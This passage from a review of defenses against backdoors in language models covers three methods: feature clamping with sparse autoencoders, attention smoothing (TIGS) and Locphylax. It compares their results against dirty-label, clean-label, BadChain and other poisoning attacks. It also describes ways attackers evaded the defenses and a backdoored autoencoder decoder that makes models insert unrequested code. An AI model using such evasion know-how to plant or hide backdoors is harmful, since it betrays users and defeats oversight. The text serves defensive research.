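|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Dirty-label | 99.8% → 2.1% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 97.2% → 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Clean-label | 96.9% → 2.1% | 94.1% → 93.1% | 93.5% → 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dirty-label | 99.8% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 92.4% | 72.0% → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Clean-label | 96.6% → 7.9% | 93.3% → 91.1% | 84.6% → 5.4% |
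| Qwen2.5-7B | Dirty-label | 99.8% → 5.7% | 94.5% → 93.0% | 93.1% → 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clean-label | 98.1% → 3.9% | 93.4% → 92.3% | 90.4% → 5.8% |

Clamping worked less well on harmful requests when the trigger was a writing style. Those attacks still succeeded 13.8% to 28.2% of the time, depending on the model and attack type. Clean accuracy on this data set stayed close to 100%, but the test is so easy that it may not reveal moderate damage. On the other two tasks, clean accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points for any single attack.

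The attack success rates are somewhat optimistic, because Zeng and colleagues report the lowest rate they found with little loss of accuracy. A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they couldn't choose settings this way. When the reference values came from a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, no attack succeeded more than 15.4% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed about the same or rose. But a defender who has such a model could use it instead.

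Of the five defenses compared, only clamping worked against both attack types. On Llama, BEEAR and CRoW reduced the success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 16% or 17% but left that of clean-label attacks at around 90%. RepGuard did the reverse, and DeCE left both at about 60%. Zeng and colleagues trace this difference to the features that contribute most to each attack. In dirty-label attacks, 47% of these features become strongly active only when a poisoned model receives the trigger. In clean-label attacks, the largest group (46%) is also active on normal text.

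Clean accuracy fell by about the same amount for both attack types, even though suppressing features that respond to normal text should lower it more. Those features probably have a lower t/σ, the ratio of the trigger's shift to normal variation. Clamping may have avoided the extra loss because it resets a feature to a normal value instead of removing it.

The autoencoder itself can be a security risk. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) made otherwise unchanged language models insert unrequested code by altering only an autoencoder's decoder. Defenders should therefore be as careful about the autoencoder's source as about the model's.

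### Flattening suspicious attention

Attention adds information from other tokens to a token's representation. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every token a row of weights that add up to 1. The head computes these weights by applying softmax to a row of raw scores. Unlike RMSNorm, softmax depends on the scale of its input, so shrinking the scores makes the weights more even.

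Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing the Trigger*, use this in a defense called Tail-risk Intrinsic Geometric Smoothing, or TIGS. They found that a working trigger captures most of the attention in a few rows. For one attack, each input's highest concentration score had a median of 8.52 when the backdoor worked, 2.85 when the trigger was present but failed, and 2.14 for clean inputs.

Normal models also concentrate attention on some tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text. TIGS therefore ignores special markers and punctuation when it looks for suspicious rows. It scores how unevenly a row spreads its attention over the remaining content tokens:

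log(number of content tokens) − entropy of their weights.

A row's score is zero if its weights are equal and highest if one token has all the weight. A head's score is the average of its five highest row scores, because an average over all rows could hide a few extreme ones. A head counts as suspicious if its score is high in absolute terms or compared with other heads in the same layer. TIGS makes a large change to a row only if both the row and its head look suspicious. It needs no clean data, and on clean prompts it changed only about 0.5% to 0.6% of rows.

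The defense then makes two corrections. The weak one shrinks the raw scores of the content tokens, which evens out their weights but preserves their ranking. The strong one reduces the weights of all other tokens and moves the freed weight to the content tokens. In the example below, the weak correction halves the raw scores and the strong one cuts the start marker's weight to a quarter.

| Token | Original weight | After the weak correction | After both |
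|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Trigger | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Each of two ordinary words | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Fan and colleagues keep the first correction weak to preserve the meaning of the text. They add the strong correction because the weak one changes little when the content tokens receive only a small part of the row's attention. In this example, however, the strong correction also returns some attention to the trigger. The trigger's attention still falls from 18 times that of each ordinary word to about 4 times, entirely because of the weak correction.

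The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on math problems, chat prompts and safety prompts. BadEdit plants a backdoor by editing weights, and Virtual Prompt Injection makes the model act as if the prompt contained a hidden instruction. BadChain corrupts the model's reasoning steps, and EmbedX alters the vectors that represent rare word parts.

| Attack | Attack success, math | Clean accuracy, math | Attack success, chat | Attack success, safety |
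|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 99.2% → 9.6% | 82.5% → 80.1% | 98.7% → 6.5% | 99.4% → 8.7% |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 95.8% → 4.2% | 82.5% → 80.6% | 94.2% → 8.4% | 96.5% → 6.7% |
| BadChain | 98.4% → 10.5% | 81.8% → 80.5% | 92.8% → 6.5% | 95.1% → 7.8% |
| EmbedX | 97.7% → 14.0% | 82.3% → 80.1% | 96.9% → 18.7% | 98.1% → 14.9% |

Clean accuracy on math fell by 1.3 to 2.4 points. TIGS also made responses 12.9% slower in a test with 512-token prompts. The slowdown is fairly small because the defense acts only while the model processes the prompt. Applying it throughout the response as well raised the slowdown to 42.6% and barely improved protection against BadChain.

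TIGS was less effective on models that write out long chains of reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the BadChain attack still succeeded 19.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.8%. Extending TIGS to the first 32 tokens of the response lowered attack success to 12.5%, but clean accuracy fell further, to 81.6%.

Results were also worse on very long prompts. With 32,000 tokens of context, TIGS changed 6.2% of clean rows, BadChain succeeded 18.4% of the time, and clean accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 80.5% at normal lengths. Fan and colleagues don't give the undefended model's accuracy at that length, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from TIGS.

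An attacker can also avoid relying on concentrated attention. Some models send each token to one of several specialized subnetworks, called experts. Fan and colleagues built a backdoor that sends the trigger to a corrupted expert, and it still succeeded 64.2% of the time after TIGS. They also trained a BadChain model to spread the trigger's effect over many attention heads. The most successful version evaded the defense 62.4% of the time, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 71.5%, which a user might notice.

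### Gathering backdoors together

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes Locphylax, a method that removes an unknown backdoor by first planting two more. It trains the suspect model to answer two triggers chosen by the defender with a harmless fixed phrase, "What can I say". An extra training term pulls the final-layer representations for each trigger toward their own average and toward the other trigger's average. If the two averages are (8, 0) and (0, 8), this term could bring them together at (4, 4). A contraction would instead pull both averages and the clean representations toward the center.

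The model tends to group the attacker's trigger with the new ones. In the researchers' examples, prompts with the attacker's trigger also began to produce "What can I say". The second stage retrains the model to respond correctly to triggered inputs, and the correction carries over to the attacker's trigger.

Tests on one Qwen model support the idea that the triggers come to rely on the same parts of the model. Before the new triggers were added, the attacker's trigger depended most on layer 18. Afterward it depended on layer 4, as the new ones did, and disrupting a single attention head in that layer reduced its success by about 94% on average. Lin and colleagues don't report results without the extra training term, so it is unclear how much the gathering helps beyond training over the old backdoor.

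The main tests used sentiment classification, with a backdoor that added "Aha" before the answer. The table compares Locphylax with ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, averaged over three triggers. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy.

| Model | No defense | Ordinary fine-tuning | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.60% / 93.45% | 41.47% / 93.77% | 5.88% / 94.59% |
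| Llama-3-8B | 94.98% / 95.10% | 90.29% / 95.67% | 2.92% / 95.43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.33% / 94.27% | 89.58% / 94.73% | 4.42% / 94.38% |

Locphylax barely reduced clean accuracy, even compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Average scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also stayed between 63% and 64%. Unlike clamping and TIGS, Locphylax retrains the model, so it can recover lost accuracy.

Lin and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes the model begin with a refusal and then give a harmful answer. After the defense, none of the 26 test prompts activated it in either of two models, but with so few prompts the true success rate could still be about 11%. A trigger based on sentence structure still succeeded 23.07% of the time after the defense.

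### Effects on open-ended text

Classification accuracy can miss a decline in the quality of longer answers, and only Fan and colleagues measured that quality on ordinary prompts. They first used an automatic score to measure how similar each response was in meaning to a clean model's response. The average score was between 88% and 92% before TIGS, and TIGS lowered it by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Fan and colleagues describe this measure as coarse.

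Fan and colleagues then used GPT-4 to compare responses from the same model with and without TIGS on 200 chat prompts and 200 safety prompts. On the chat prompts, 83.5% of comparisons were ties, the undefended model won 12.0%, and the defended model won 4.5%. On the safety prompts, 88.5% were ties, the undefended model won 8.5%, and the defended model won 3.0%. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, which may hide some small differences. Fan and colleagues suggest that flatter attention sometimes makes the model worse at following demanding instructions.

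Zeng and colleagues tested clamping only in classification-style settings and left open-ended generation to future work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) provides some evidence that similar interventions can affect generated text. It studies a backdoor that makes a model switch languages, and turning off selected autoencoder features suppressed the switch. However, this was easier than a defender's usual task because the researchers knew the trigger and used it to find the features.

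Lin and colleagues tested generated text only to see whether triggers still produced harmful answers. They report no test of the quality of open-ended answers to clean prompts. Sentiment accuracy and a multiple-choice exam wouldn't show whether Locphylax had made the model's writing less helpful or coherent.

A few accuracy tests can miss how a backdoor changes a model. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models scored about the same on three standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the backdoored models scored anywhere from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. They were also easier to manipulate with prompts unrelated to the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that simple fine-tuned backdoors like these are unrealistic because normal checks would keep the models out of use. Many of the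 backdoors used to test clamping and Locphylax were of this kind, so those defenses may do worse against a more careful attacker.
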